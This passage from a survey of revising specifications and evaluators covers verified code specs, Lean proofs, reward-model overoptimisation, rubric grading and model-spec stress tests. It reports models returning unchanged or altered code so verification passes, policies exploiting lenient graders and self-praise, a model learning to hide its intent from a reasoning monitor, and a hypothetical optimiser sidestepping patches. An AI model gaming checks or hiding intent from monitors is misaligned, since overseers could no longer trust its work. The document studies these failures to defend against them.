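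Ye and colleagues measured the system on VERINA, a benchmark that scores specifications with private tests. They also tried simpler forms of revision with two of the models:

| Method | Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no revision | 59.0% | 29.3% |
| Revision guided by the model's own judgement | 72.2% | 27.0% |
| Revision guided by tests, without separate requirements or tracing | 73.8% | 20.9% |
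| VeriSpecGen without the final round of harder tests | 81.0% | 48.9% |
| Full VeriSpecGen | 86.6% | 50.3% |

The full system improved all five models tested, by 7.2 to 31.8 points. When the models revised by their own judgement, Claude Opus 4.5 gained 13.2 points but the smaller Qwen model lost 2.3. With tests but no tracing, the Qwen model lost 8.4 points, presumably because it could not identify which part of the specification had caused a failure.

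Ye and colleagues conclude that splitting the request into requirements matters most. Their experiment does not quite show this, because the variant without separate requirements also lacked the tracing. A variant that kept the requirements but not the tracing would have separated the two effects.

The system's tests can also be mislabelled, because in these experiments a language model wrote the program that supplied the expected outputs. If the model misreads the request in the same way when it writes the program and the specification, the wrong specification will agree with the tests. Lahiri's collection includes such a misreading. Asked to remove every element that had duplicates, GPT-4 wrote a specification that kept one copy of each. For [1, 2, 2, 3] the user wanted [1, 3], but the specification required [1, 2, 3].

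VERINA's private tests can expose such mistakes, so the 86.6% is good evidence that the method works on these problems. A user with a new task has no private tests and would have to check some of the expected outputs themselves. Ye and colleagues suggest human feedback as an alternative source of correct answers.

The loop does not always produce a successful specification, either. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and up to ten revisions per problem, it succeeded on 6,842 of 11,981 programming-contest problems, or 57%. The researchers then trained smaller models on records of these runs. Training on the steps of writing and revising raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on VERINA from 14.7% to 30.3%, while training on the finished specifications alone lowered it to 9.5%. The steps provided almost 18 times as many training examples, so the comparison does not show that revisions are more instructive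 than finished specifications.

### How common weak specifications are

Lahiri later worked with Md Rakib Hossain Misu, whose group had collected the Dafny programs, on *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of specifications for Java methods. They used two older tools and 11 prompts, each with six language models, on the SpecGenBench and FormalBench benchmarks. The verifier accepted 14,936 specifications.

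Of the accepted cases, 22.7% had no postcondition, and more than half of that group contained no specification at all. The model had returned the original program, so the verifier had no specification to check. One combination of prompt and model had a success rate of 38.5% on FormalBench, although all 255 of its verified outputs were programs without specifications. In another 5.6% of the accepted cases, the model had changed the code, so the proof was about a different program from the one in the task.

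A specification with more content can still be poor. One method swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. The specification generated for it had a precondition that allowed only characters from "A" to "z" in the computer's ordering, and a postcondition that a lower-case letter must produce some capital letter. A program that returned "Q" for every input would meet this specification. The precondition also excluded "+" and "~", which the real method handles correctly. The specification therefore has to restrict the output more and allow more inputs.

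An agent cannot learn from a single score that it needs to make both changes. Misu and colleagues' framework, also called Spec-Harness, gives four scores instead. They measure whether the precondition admits valid inputs and excludes invalid ones, and whether the postcondition accepts correct outputs and excludes wrong ones. A verdict counts only if the verifier proves it, which avoids mistaking a failed proof for a fault in the specification.

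Only 35.6% of the verified specifications passed at least three quarters of the checks on correct outputs and three quarters of those on wrong outputs. Houdini, an older tool, had the largest gap between verification and performance on these checks. It had the highest verification rates, 94% on SpecGenBench and 67% on FormalBench, but produced a specification that met both thresholds for only 2% and 0% of the tasks, respectively.

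Houdini starts with many candidate conditions from fixed templates and removes those that the verifier disproves. The verifier never disproves a precondition, because a precondition only restricts the inputs. Contradictory preconditions therefore accumulate until no input can satisfy them all, and the program then meets any postcondition trivially. Houdini had the highest verification rate of the tools compared, but in 90.7% of its verified specifications with a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid test input.

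More recent agents have the same problem to a lesser degree. Misu and colleagues gave three agents a verifier, first without the four scores and then with them. Without the scores, Codex, running GPT-6.1 Sol, verified 88% of its specifications on SpecGenBench, but ended only 60% of the tasks with a specification that met the standard. With the scores, it met the standard on 75% of the tasks, and its verification rate stayed the same. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, improved from meeting the standard on 52% of the tasks to 62%, but its verification rate fell from 86% to 74%.

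The final scoring used tests that the agents had not received feedback on, so these gains did not come from fitting particular examples. All three agents improved on both benchmarks, but the gain was statistically significant in only three of the six comparisons. The verification rate was lower, probably because stronger postconditions are harder to prove and because agents were instructed to submit once two of the scores reached the target. In 37 tasks, Claude Code reached the target and submitted a specification that did not verify.

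The four scores are themselves a proxy. Two experienced Java programmers rated 100 specifications, and the three-quarters standard matched their judgement on 67. Like TestSuiteBench, the scores treat the existing program's behaviour as correct, including any bugs.

### Four briefs for one theorem

In mathematics, people often know exactly which theorem they want to prove but explain only part of how to prove it. Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, used Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 to write about 30,000 lines of Lean on statistical learning theory, which studies how well a model trained on a sample performs on new data. People planned the proofs and the agent wrote them, over about 500 hours of supervised work.

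The agent received a written brief for each task, with the target statement, pointers to existing results, a proof plan and some rules. A proof counted only if Lean accepted it with no added axioms and no `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Zhang and colleagues estimate that unstructured instructions failed about 70% of the time, while structured briefs failed on the first attempt about 15% of the time.

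One theorem needed four versions of the brief. It states that, for a suitable function *f* and a standard normal variable *X*,

Ent(*f*(*X*)²) ≤ 2 E[*f*′(*X*)²],

where E is the average and Ent(*Y*) = E[*Y* log *Y*] − E[*Y*] log E[*Y*], a measure of how much *Y* varies. In other words, a function's slope limits how much its square can vary. The group had already proved this for smooth functions that are zero outside a bounded region. They wanted to extend it to any continuously differentiable *f* for which *f*(*X*)² and *f*′(*X*)² have finite averages.

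The usual method approximates *f* by a sequence of the simpler functions and shows that the inequality still holds in the limit. This requires one argument about the slopes and another about the entropy, Ent. The entropy argument uses Fatou's lemma, which bounds the integral of a limit by the limit of the integrals, provided the functions are never negative. But entropy involves *t* log *t*, which is negative when *t* is between 0 and 1 (about −0.35 at *t* = 0.5, for example).

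- *Version 1* asked for the whole theorem and described the entropy step loosely as a Fatou-type argument. The agent failed because the lemma in Lean's library does not allow negative values. The authors had not explained how to deal with them.
- *Version 2* asked only for the entropy step and listed existing results that the proof would need. The agent kept reporting `sorry`, because the extra references did not solve the problem of negative values.
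- *Version 3* asked only for the argument about slopes. Proving this separately left the entropy step as the one remaining obstacle.
- *Version 4* returned to the whole theorem and supplied the missing trick. Since *t* log *t* never falls below −1/e, or about −0.37, adding 1/e makes it non-negative. Fatou's lemma then applies, and the proof subtracts 1/e at the end. The brief also told the agent to use a Lean number type that allows infinite values and to convert back afterwards. The agent succeeded at the first attempt.

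Versions 1 and 4 had the same theorem as their goal, so the successful revision changed only the guidance. This revision resembles the hint that helped AlphaEvolve find better sets in a finite plane without any change to its evaluation function. Zhang and colleagues report that repeating an unsuccessful brief almost never worked, but that they learned from each failure what they had left unexplained.

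The theorem was fixed and Lean rejected any incomplete proof, however persuasive the agent's account of it, so a bad brief led to a visible failure rather than a false success. With the key-value stores, by contrast, an omission from the requirements let a useless program earn a high score.

This protection depends on stating the right theorem. In three other cases the group had written a false statement, and several rounds of AI review had missed the mistake. One statement used the area of a rectangle as an upper bound on the area under a curve, which works if the curve falls across the interval but can fail if it rises. The agent kept reporting `sorry` and proposed increasingly drastic changes to the proof. A person eventually found the error by constructing a counterexample.

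Zhang and colleagues describe a successful proof of a false statement as the most dangerous failure they encountered. But Lean had not accepted a proof in any of the three cases, and could not have if it is sound. The failures were visible, though they looked the same as failures caused by a poor brief. A true statement that differs from the intended one is more dangerous. For example, a theorem with contradictory assumptions is true for the same reason that Houdini's specifications verified, and an agent might prove it very quickly.

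They recommend that a person review every statement before the agent begins, look for counterexamples to any non-obvious inequality, and treat a persistent `sorry` as a reason to recheck the statement. Formal work also exposes unstated assumptions. Textbook versions of Dudley's theorem, one of the project's main results, often omit the condition that certain averages are finite. The Lean version had to include every condition its proof used.

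### What a stricter specification guarantees

*Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, a system for reinforcement learning tasks written as logical formulas, such as reaching one region and then another while avoiding walls. A formula can be correct and still give the learning agent too little guidance. AutoSpec changes the formula, but only by making it stricter.

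In one AutoSpec example, an agent in a nine-room building has to reach a middle region and then a goal. Part of the middle region is a trap the agent cannot escape, so entering it completes the first half of the task but makes the second half impossible. AutoSpec compares successful and failed runs and removes the trap from the middle region.

This is refinement in the formal sense, because every run that satisfies the new specification also satisfies the old one. AutoSpec can shrink a target region, enlarge the area to avoid, add a waypoint, restrict the starting states of a stage, or direct the agent through another region already in the specification. Ambadkar and colleagues prove that each of these changes preserves the original requirements.

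In a test where the goal region included a trap, the success rate rose from 15% to 85%. In mazes of 100 rooms with randomly placed walls and regions, it rose from about 20% to 60%, while the average running time increased from about 240 to 390 seconds. But AutoSpec needs some successful runs to learn from. One learning algorithm spread its exploration too thinly, so several stages of a 100-room task had no successes and AutoSpec could not refine them.

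For general environments with continuous states, it is *undecidable* whether a policy reaches a region with at least a given probability, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly in every case. Ambadkar and colleagues conclude that no refinement algorithm can be both *sound* (returning only true refinements) and *complete* (finding a suitable refinement whenever one exists). AutoSpec guarantees soundness.

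Soundness guarantees much less if the original specification was wrong. For example, the right repair to the specification for shared elements is to make it stricter by requiring every shared value to be in the result. But requiring the result to be empty would also make it stricter, because the empty list meets both original postconditions. Either change could be proved stricter, so such a proof doesn't show that a revision is right.

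Making a specification stricter also cannot restore behaviour that the original excluded by mistake. GPT-4's specification for removing duplicates required [1, 2, 3] where the user wanted [1, 3], and every stricter version would still exclude [1, 3]. If a robot's specification bans a corridor that is actually safe, no refinement can allow the robot to use it.

AutoSpec's use of successful runs could make an omission in the specification worse. Suppose a delivery robot has to reach a gate while avoiding walls, and the specification's author forgot to mention a flower bed on the shortest route. Most successful runs cross the flower bed. AutoSpec places a new waypoint using the midpoints of successful runs, so the waypoint could be in the flower bed. The refined specification would then require every delivery to cross it, which the original only allowed.

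The guarantee is therefore most useful when the original specification is correct but hard to learn from, the case AutoSpec addresses. It suits people who settle the specification in advance, but a system restricted to strict refinements could not have made either of the changes that Swartout and Balzer describe.

### Assumptions outside the proof

Even a correct specification and a valid proof leave some assumptions unchecked, because a verifier works with a mathematical model of the program and the machine. Misu and colleagues mention that the arithmetic in their verifier, OpenJML, ignores overflow. In Java, adding 1 to 2,147,483,647, the largest value an `int` can hold, produces a large negative number. A proof that treats integers as unlimited can therefore hold for the model while the real program returns a wrong answer.

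A distributed system runs on several machines that communicate over a network. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca and colleagues reviewed and tested three such systems that had formal proofs of correctness. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results to clients. The bugs arose because the real systems violated assumptions the proofs relied on, mostly where verified code interacted with unverified code.

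Most of these were unmeasured assumptions, like the regular order of food and poison in Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune's experiment. A proof of crash recovery for one of Jitskit's key-value stores would also depend on a model of what the disk retains when power fails. If the disk behaved differently, the store could lose data even though the proof was correct. Cutting the power to a real machine would be more likely to reveal the problem than checking the proof again.

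## Rewards and rubrics revised during model training

Nobody can prove that an answer to a medical question is helpful, because nobody has an exact definition of helpfulness to prove it against. Developers who train language models on such questions rely on judgements instead. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses and choose the better one. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that score higher. Here the language model is the policy and the reward model is the evaluator.

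The reward model gives each response a number *R*. Developers usually train it on the assumption that a person prefers response A to response B with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^(*R*(B) − *R*(A))),

so a lead of one point means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of two points means 88%.

The comparisons take the place of a written specification. The people who make them may follow written instructions, but the reward model learns only from their choices. If every response in the data was polite, none of those choices depended on politeness, so the data does not train the reward model to penalise a rude response.

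### The overoptimisation curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao and two colleagues at OpenAI measured what happens when a language model is optimised heavily against a reward model. Having people judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on its comparisons, optimised a language model against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

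They measured how far training had gone by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which compares the probabilities the language model gives to responses before and after. Writing *d* for its square root, they found that the gold score followed

*d*(α − β*d*) when the search kept the best of *n* responses, and

*d*(α − β log *d*) under reinforcement learning.

The constant α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly it fades. Both depend on the reward model and its data.

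With invented constants of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score on the first curve peaks at 1.0 when the search keeps the best of about 150 responses. It falls to 0.66 with 60,000 responses and to 0, the average for a single response, with 24 million. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 responses, then confirmed it in an experiment with up to 60,000.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) attributes most of the decline in gold score to extremal Goodhart effects, because the language model moves towards kinds of response that were absent from the reward model's training data. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the decline. A larger language model did not make it worse, as its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the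 same effect in methods that train on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model, and the reinforcement learning formula fits those methods too.

The experiment measures the gap between the proxy and the labels. Gao and colleagues point out a second gap, between the labels and what people want, which can arise when raters choose a response that only appears to meet their intent. The experiment cannot measure this gap because it defines the gold model's preferences as the truth.

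### Reward models retrained on fresh responses

A reward model trained only at the start is not trained on the responses that the language model writes later, so an obvious fix is to collect new comparisons and retrain it. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If *k* rounds, each with a new reward model, cover the same total distance *d* as a single round, the final gold score rises by β*d* log *k*. Going from one round to four adds about 1.4β*d*, and gaining the same amount again takes 16 rounds in total. The prediction assumes that α and β stay constant across rounds.

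Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the method over four rounds. Each round had the same steps:

1. The current language model writes two responses to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. A gold model with 7 billion parameters picks the better one.
3. A new reward model trains on the comparisons.
4. Reinforcement learning optimises the language model against the new reward model.

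In the baseline, which used only the first round, the gold score collapsed and became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, every way of combining the data or the reward models kept the gold score positive at similar KL divergences, provided the language model restarted from its original state each round. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

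Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. The number of comparisons may have helped, as well as their freshness. By the fourth round the combined set held about 4,000 comparisons, and Gao and colleagues had found that their own reward models barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000. Training a reward model on 4,000 comparisons of the original model's responses would have separated the two effects. Freshness seems to help by itself, because using only the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first round.

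The language model's starting point mattered as much as the data. When each round continued from the previous round's model, the model overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. A better evaluator did not undo what the model had learned from the faulty one, much as descendants in an evolutionary search inherit an exploit. Restarting avoids this but also discards any real progress.

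These models were small by current standards, with 410 million parameters for the language model and at most 160 million for the reward models. The gold model's answers were also consistent, which people's may not be.

### Rubrics

A reward model combines what people want and how to recognise it in one set of learned numbers. A *rubric* separates the two. It lists weighted criteria for a particular prompt, and a language model acting as grader decides which ones a response meets. In the simplest case, the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. The rubric is the specification and the grader is the evaluator, so a developer can ask which of the two has failed.

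*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric's only criterion awards 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two responses mention this and both earn 9 out of 9, although one adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide and the other adds an unneeded remark about how the solid dissolves in acid.

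The training method, GRPO, compares each reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. If these two responses were the whole group, both rewards would equal the average and the model would learn nothing from them. If the rubric gained a 3-point criterion for avoiding irrelevant detail, the first response would still earn full marks and the second would earn 9 out of 12. GRPO divides each reward's difference from the average by the spread of the rewards, which gives +1 for the first response and −1 for the second. The result would be the same if the new criterion were worth a tenth of a point, so even a minor criterion can have a large effect on training when responses tie on everything else.

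### Criteria written during training

Rezaei and colleagues argue that no one can list every fault in advance, because some appear only as training proceeds. One such fault is self-praise, in which a response announces that its advice is the most relevant and the grader believes it. Their method, OnlineRubrics, adds criteria before each update:

1. The current language model writes eight responses to a prompt, and a control model writes eight more. The control is either the original model or the version from the previous step.
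2. Another language model, o3-mini, compares the responses in pairs and turns the differences into criteria that the rubric does not already cover.
3. It merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. The grader scores the responses on the old and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the model.

The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on everyday prompts with human-written rubrics and tested it on two benchmarks in which a model judges the answers. The figures are percentage win rates. The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers.

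| Training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Fixed human rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Fixed rubrics plus general requirements | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| Criteria drawn from single responses | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| OnlineRubrics, original model as control | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| OnlineRubrics, previous step as control | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

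OnlineRubrics beat fixed human rubrics on all three measures, but the length-controlled win rates show that much of the improvement on AlpacaEval came from longer answers. Fixed rubrics raised the ordinary win rate by 16 points but left the length-controlled rate unchanged. On the length-controlled measure, a fixed list of general requirements did about as well as one of the two online versions.

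After separate training on expert science and mathematics questions, the better online version scored 38.1% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, compared with 36.2% for fixed human rubrics. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 80.5%, compared with 79.9%. The gains are small. Both tests have definite right answers, so their scores are harder to raise through style.

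Rezaei and colleagues also prove a bound on the error in the direction of each training step. They assume that a complete set of true criteria exists and that the rubric contains some of them. The error is then at most the total weight of the missing criteria, multiplied by a factor that depends on the policy. Adding a true criterion lowers this bound. The proof does not cover adding a false one, which can happen when a model writes the criteria and no person approves them.

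In the limewater example, Rezaei and colleagues treat "This reaction is specific to CO2" as a desirable feature that the original rubric omitted. The sentence is false, because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky. Comparing a response that contains it with one that doesn't could therefore produce a criterion that rewards a false statement.

*DR Tulu* (2025) applies rubrics that evolve during training to "deep research", in which a model searches the web and writes a long answer. Its instructions require the model to support every non-trivial claim with retrieved evidence and to cite the snippet containing that evidence. Someone who writes the rubric beforehand cannot know which facts the search will find, which is a good reason to add criteria later. The citation rule can also be exploited, because a grader that checks only that a citation is present would accept one that does not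 support the claim.

### Lenient graders and one-sided rubrics

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured grader failures and rubric failures separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with fixed rubrics, once with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). They then used three frontier models from different companies as reference judges.

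To find evaluator gaps, the researchers took the criteria that the grader had begun to credit since the previous checkpoint and calculated the weighted share that all three reference judges rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upwards. On science questions before training, the weak grader wrongly credited 19.8% of criteria and wrongly refused 4.4%. A search for high scores exploits only the wrongly credited criteria.

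The most common mistake, about a third of all cases, was to give credit for a two-part criterion when the response met only one part. Another was to accept a response that was on the right topic but never made the required claim. The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same.

The researchers found a warning sign that needs no outside judges. They gave the trained model the rubric, collected its responses, and measured how likely it was to write the same responses without the rubric. This likelihood peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the reference judges' score, while the weak grader's score was still rising. Because the sign depends on the rubric, it can hardly reveal a requirement that the rubric omits.

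To test for specification gaps, the reference judges compared the original model with the one trained under the strong grader on medical questions. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original on completeness, but 0.85 lower on factual correctness, 1.10 lower on relevance and 2.91 lower on conciseness.

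The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% depended on the response being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes a similar pattern, in which attributes missing from the proxy decline when they compete with those it includes.

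HealthBench, an outside benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, gave only partial protection. It exposed the weak grader, because the model trained with that grader peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. But the model trained with the strong grader kept improving on HealthBench until the end, although the judges without a rubric preferred the original. About 76% of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics also rewards presence, so the benchmark has much the same gap.

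Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration once, and their reference judges are models that may share errors with the graders. They also say that their evidence about presence and absence is correlational. They propose to test it by adding negative criteria, changing the weights, or updating the rubrics online with OnlineRubrics, the method from the earlier paper, which shares four authors with theirs. The online test would be useful because OnlineRubrics produces criteria against padding, such as avoiding "over-enumeration".

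Other work from 2026 intervenes at different points:

- Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a grader. This lets them see when the policy begins to exploit each one, which is hard to establish when several unknown biases are mixed together.
- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes removing a random selection of criteria at every training step, so that the policy never faces quite the same rubric twice.
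- *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing defects in the rubric before training starts, on the grounds that methods applied during training leave those defects in place.

Randomly dropping criteria cannot add one that the rubric lacks. Repairing the rubric before training can add it, but only if a person or test finds the omission without using the trained policy's responses.

### When the evaluator and the policy share an error

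*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes a risk of revising the evaluator during training. The policy learns from the evaluator while developers revise the evaluator using the policy's outputs, a process the survey calls *co-adaptation*. The policy and the evaluator may then come to share an error that neither training nor revision corrects.

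Suppose, for example, that a language model has learned the false claim that a certain drug is safe in pregnancy, and a copy of the same model grades its answers. The policy repeats the claim and the grader approves it. If developers then retrain the grader on its own approvals, its confidence in the claim grows, and more rounds would entrench the claim further. The policy scores highly and the grader never disagrees with it, so nothing in the loop reveals the error.

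The danger is greatest in *self-rewarding* systems, where one model both writes responses and judges them. The survey reports that in URPO, one such system, purely self-generated rewards often failed to produce a reliable evaluator. Wang, Tian and colleagues conclude that developers must keep using human preference data.

Their second proposal is adversarial training of the evaluator. In APO, the reward model and the language model are trained against each other, so the reward model adapts to whatever the language model currently does to earn a high score, without needing new human labels at every step. This is a weaker check than human data, because an adversary can find responses that score highly, but something else has to establish that they are bad. In the drug example, an adversary with the same false belief would not detect the error.

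The evidence that shared errors are common is weaker than the survey suggests. The survey cites Wolf and colleagues and Baker and colleagues for its statement that policies and evaluators often converge on shared blind spots. Wolf and colleagues found that reward models came closer to the gold model over successive rounds. Baker and colleagues, as the survey describes their work, used a monitor that read a model's written reasoning. When training began to reward the model for satisfying the monitor, the model learned to hide its intent and kept exploiting the task. This evasion is a serious failure, but the monitor did not come to share the model's error.

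Wolf and colleagues' result is compatible with the survey's warning. Their gold model was outside the training loop and its labels for every new batch were correct by definition, so their experiment shows what retraining can do with a perfect external standard. OnlineRubrics has only a partial external standard: human-written criteria stay in the rubric throughout, and the researchers also tested the model on human-written rubrics.

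### Criteria drift

Human judgement can reliably guide revisions to a specification only if it is reasonably stable. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) found that it may not be, and calls the problem *criteria drift*. The paper introduces EvalGen, a tool that helps people develop criteria for a language model's outputs and turn them into automatic checks. Users needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs helped them work out their criteria. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs a user had seen.

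Some rubric revisions are compatible with a fixed intent. Suppose a shop owner grades product descriptions written by a model, sees one that invents a discount, and adds a rule against invented discounts. She would have rejected that description on the first day too, so the rule was always part of her intent. She noticed it was missing from the specification only when she saw the output.

Other changes are harder to describe as what the same owner wanted all along. After 50 descriptions, she may decide that each should end with a suggestion for using the product, because a few did and she liked them. On the first day she would have accepted descriptions without one.

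A simple experiment could test whether people who revise their criteria are expressing a stable intent or changing it. They would grade a sample at the start, then grade it again after working through many other outputs, without seeing their old marks. If their marks stayed the same while their written criteria grew, they had been putting a stable intent into words. If the marks changed by more than ordinary inconsistency would explain, their intent had changed. A further test would show the same outputs to different groups in different orders. If the groups ended with different criteria, there was probably no single complete intent to uncover.

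If intent does change, the set *I* of acceptable results has to be defined for a particular time, and several of the methods above lose part of their justification. Keeping every old comparison worked best for Wolf and colleagues, but their gold model was fixed, whereas people's older comparisons may reflect standards they have since abandoned. The bound that Rezaei and colleagues prove assumes that the rubric is approaching a fixed set of true criteria. Scores from different rounds also can't be compared unless someone regrades the earlier outputs under the current criteria.

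The optimiser also influences the drift, because it determines which outputs people see. A user who grades only outputs that score highly on the current rubric will form new criteria from that narrow range. Including some outputs from the original model, as one version of OnlineRubrics does for its automatic comparisons, would show a human grader a wider range of outputs.

This suggests treating a specification as a record of what someone has decided so far, and marking which requirements are more settled. Intent is still not arbitrary, since the shop owner would probably object to invented discounts whatever the order of presentation.

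### Finding unclear passages in behaviour guidelines

Developers also write general guidelines for how a model should behave, often called *model specs*. These apply across all prompts, so their principles regularly conflict. For instance, a spec might require a model both to respect users' choices and to protect their health. These principles conflict when a user asks for a ten-day fasting plan, and the spec may not indicate which takes priority.

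*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes a way to find such passages before users do. The researchers generated more than 300,000 scenarios that each force a choice between values, collected responses from twelve frontier models, and looked for scenarios in which the models behaved differently. Models violated the specification 5 to 13 times as often in scenarios with high disagreement as in the others.

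The scenarios exposed principles that contradict each other, wording that allows more than one interpretation (ambiguity in Meyer's sense), and guidelines too coarse to distinguish a good response from a poor one when both comply. This coarseness would matter a great deal if a developer turned the guidelines into a rubric, because the good and poor responses would earn the same reward.

Disagreement between models is a good way to decide which passages to read first, but it does not prove that a passage is faulty. Models from different companies are trained differently, and the study found consistent differences in the values each model family prioritises. Two models may therefore disagree about a clear rule because one of them fails to follow it. A higher rate of violations could come from unclear text, poor training or both, and someone has to read the passage to find out.

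Agreement among the twelve models doesn't guarantee that the guideline covers a case, either. If all the models had learned the same habit from similar training data, they would give the same answer even where the guideline had no instruction, and the test would not detect the omission.

The study recommends that developers clarify the passages behind the strongest disagreements and repeat the process. For each clarification, developers must decide which value should give way, though the models' responses can inform that decision. For the fasting plan, a developer might have the model respect the user's choice unless there are signs of an eating disorder. The developer could then rerun the scenarios to see whether the models agree, but would need new ones to check whether the exception conflicts with another rule, such as a privacy rule that discourages questions about a user's health.

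## What revision can guarantee, and the alternatives to it

A developer who clarifies a guideline, reruns the scenarios and looks for new conflicts cannot tell when the work is finished. Computer scientists use a similar loop to write programs, and they can prove when that loop ends. In *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis* (CEGIS), developed by Armando Solar-Lezama, a *learner* proposes a program that fits all the examples so far. A *verifier* searches for an input on which the program breaks a formal specification. If it finds one, that input becomes a new example and the learner proposes another program.

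### When the loop must end

Suppose the program should return the larger of two whole numbers, *x* and *y*. The specification requires an output that is at least as large as both numbers and equal to one of them. The learner can choose from five programs. The first returns *x*, the second returns the smaller number, the third returns *y*, the fourth returns the sum and the fifth returns the larger number.

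1. The learner proposes *x*. The verifier finds that the inputs 0 and 1 give 0, which is too small. The same example rules out returning the smaller number.
2. The learner proposes *y*. The inputs 1 and 0 give 0, which is too small again.
3. The learner proposes the sum, which is correct on both examples so far. The inputs 1 and 1 give 2, which equals neither number.
4. The learner proposes the larger number, and the verifier proves that this meets the specification for every pair.

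Each counterexample eliminates at least the program the learner just proposed, so a learner choosing among five programs needs at most five rounds. *Decision Tree Learning in CEGIS-Based Termination Analysis* (2021) describes one version of the loop, which repeats until it finds a genuine solution or the examples show that none exists.

Well-chosen examples shorten the process. If the verifier had answered the first proposal with the inputs 1 and 2, it would have ruled out three candidates at once (*x*, the smaller number and the sum), and the inputs 2 and 1 would then have ruled out *y*. The number of counterexamples needed is at least the number of examples a good teacher would need to single out a program (Jha and Seshia, 2015, *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*). Simpler counterexamples are easier to read, but Jha and Seshia (2014) proved in *Are There Good Mistakes?*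 that always supplying the smallest one does not let the method solve more problems.

With infinitely many candidate programs, the loop may never end. Suppose the task is to return the input unchanged, and each candidate returns the input if it is below some limit and 0 otherwise. A limit of 1 fails on the input 1, a limit of 2 fails on 2, and so on. No finite set of examples rules out every limit. Adding the correct program to the candidates would not help a learner that always tried the next limit first.

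When somebody revises a specification after an exploit, the specification corresponds to the learner's program and the exploit to the counterexample. Only the person who knows what they wanted can fully verify the specification. Jha and Seshia let a human user answer the learner's queries but assume every answer is correct. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee for repeated updates likewise assumes that the person knows how much they value every attribute.

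Without that assumption, approval no longer proves that the program is correct. A person who tried only the inputs 0 and 1, then 1 and 0, would have accepted the sum. If the person mistakenly rejects the correct program, the loop discards it and never proposes it again. If the person's criteria change, some of the old examples may be wrong by the time the learner uses them. There is also no finite list of possible specifications, so the number of rounds has no limit. In practice the loop ends when nobody has any objections left, which may only mean that nobody has tried an input that exposes an error.

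### Patches and their neighbours

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the online reference site Arbital, gives a reason to expect many rounds of revision. Suppose an optimiser maximises an objective *U* and settles on a result *X* that people reject, so they add a penalty *P* that covers *X*. The best remaining option is often the one most similar to *X* that *P* does not cover, because whatever made *X* score well probably makes similar results score well too.

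The article imagines a machine built to make people happy. It behaves well until it becomes capable enough to consider giving them heroin, so its programmers penalise that. It then considers cocaine, then an unlisted drug, then paying somebody else to administer heroin. After each patch the machine goes back to harmless work, and a new problem appears only when it becomes capable of something new. Patches that are adequate for one optimiser may therefore fail for its successor.

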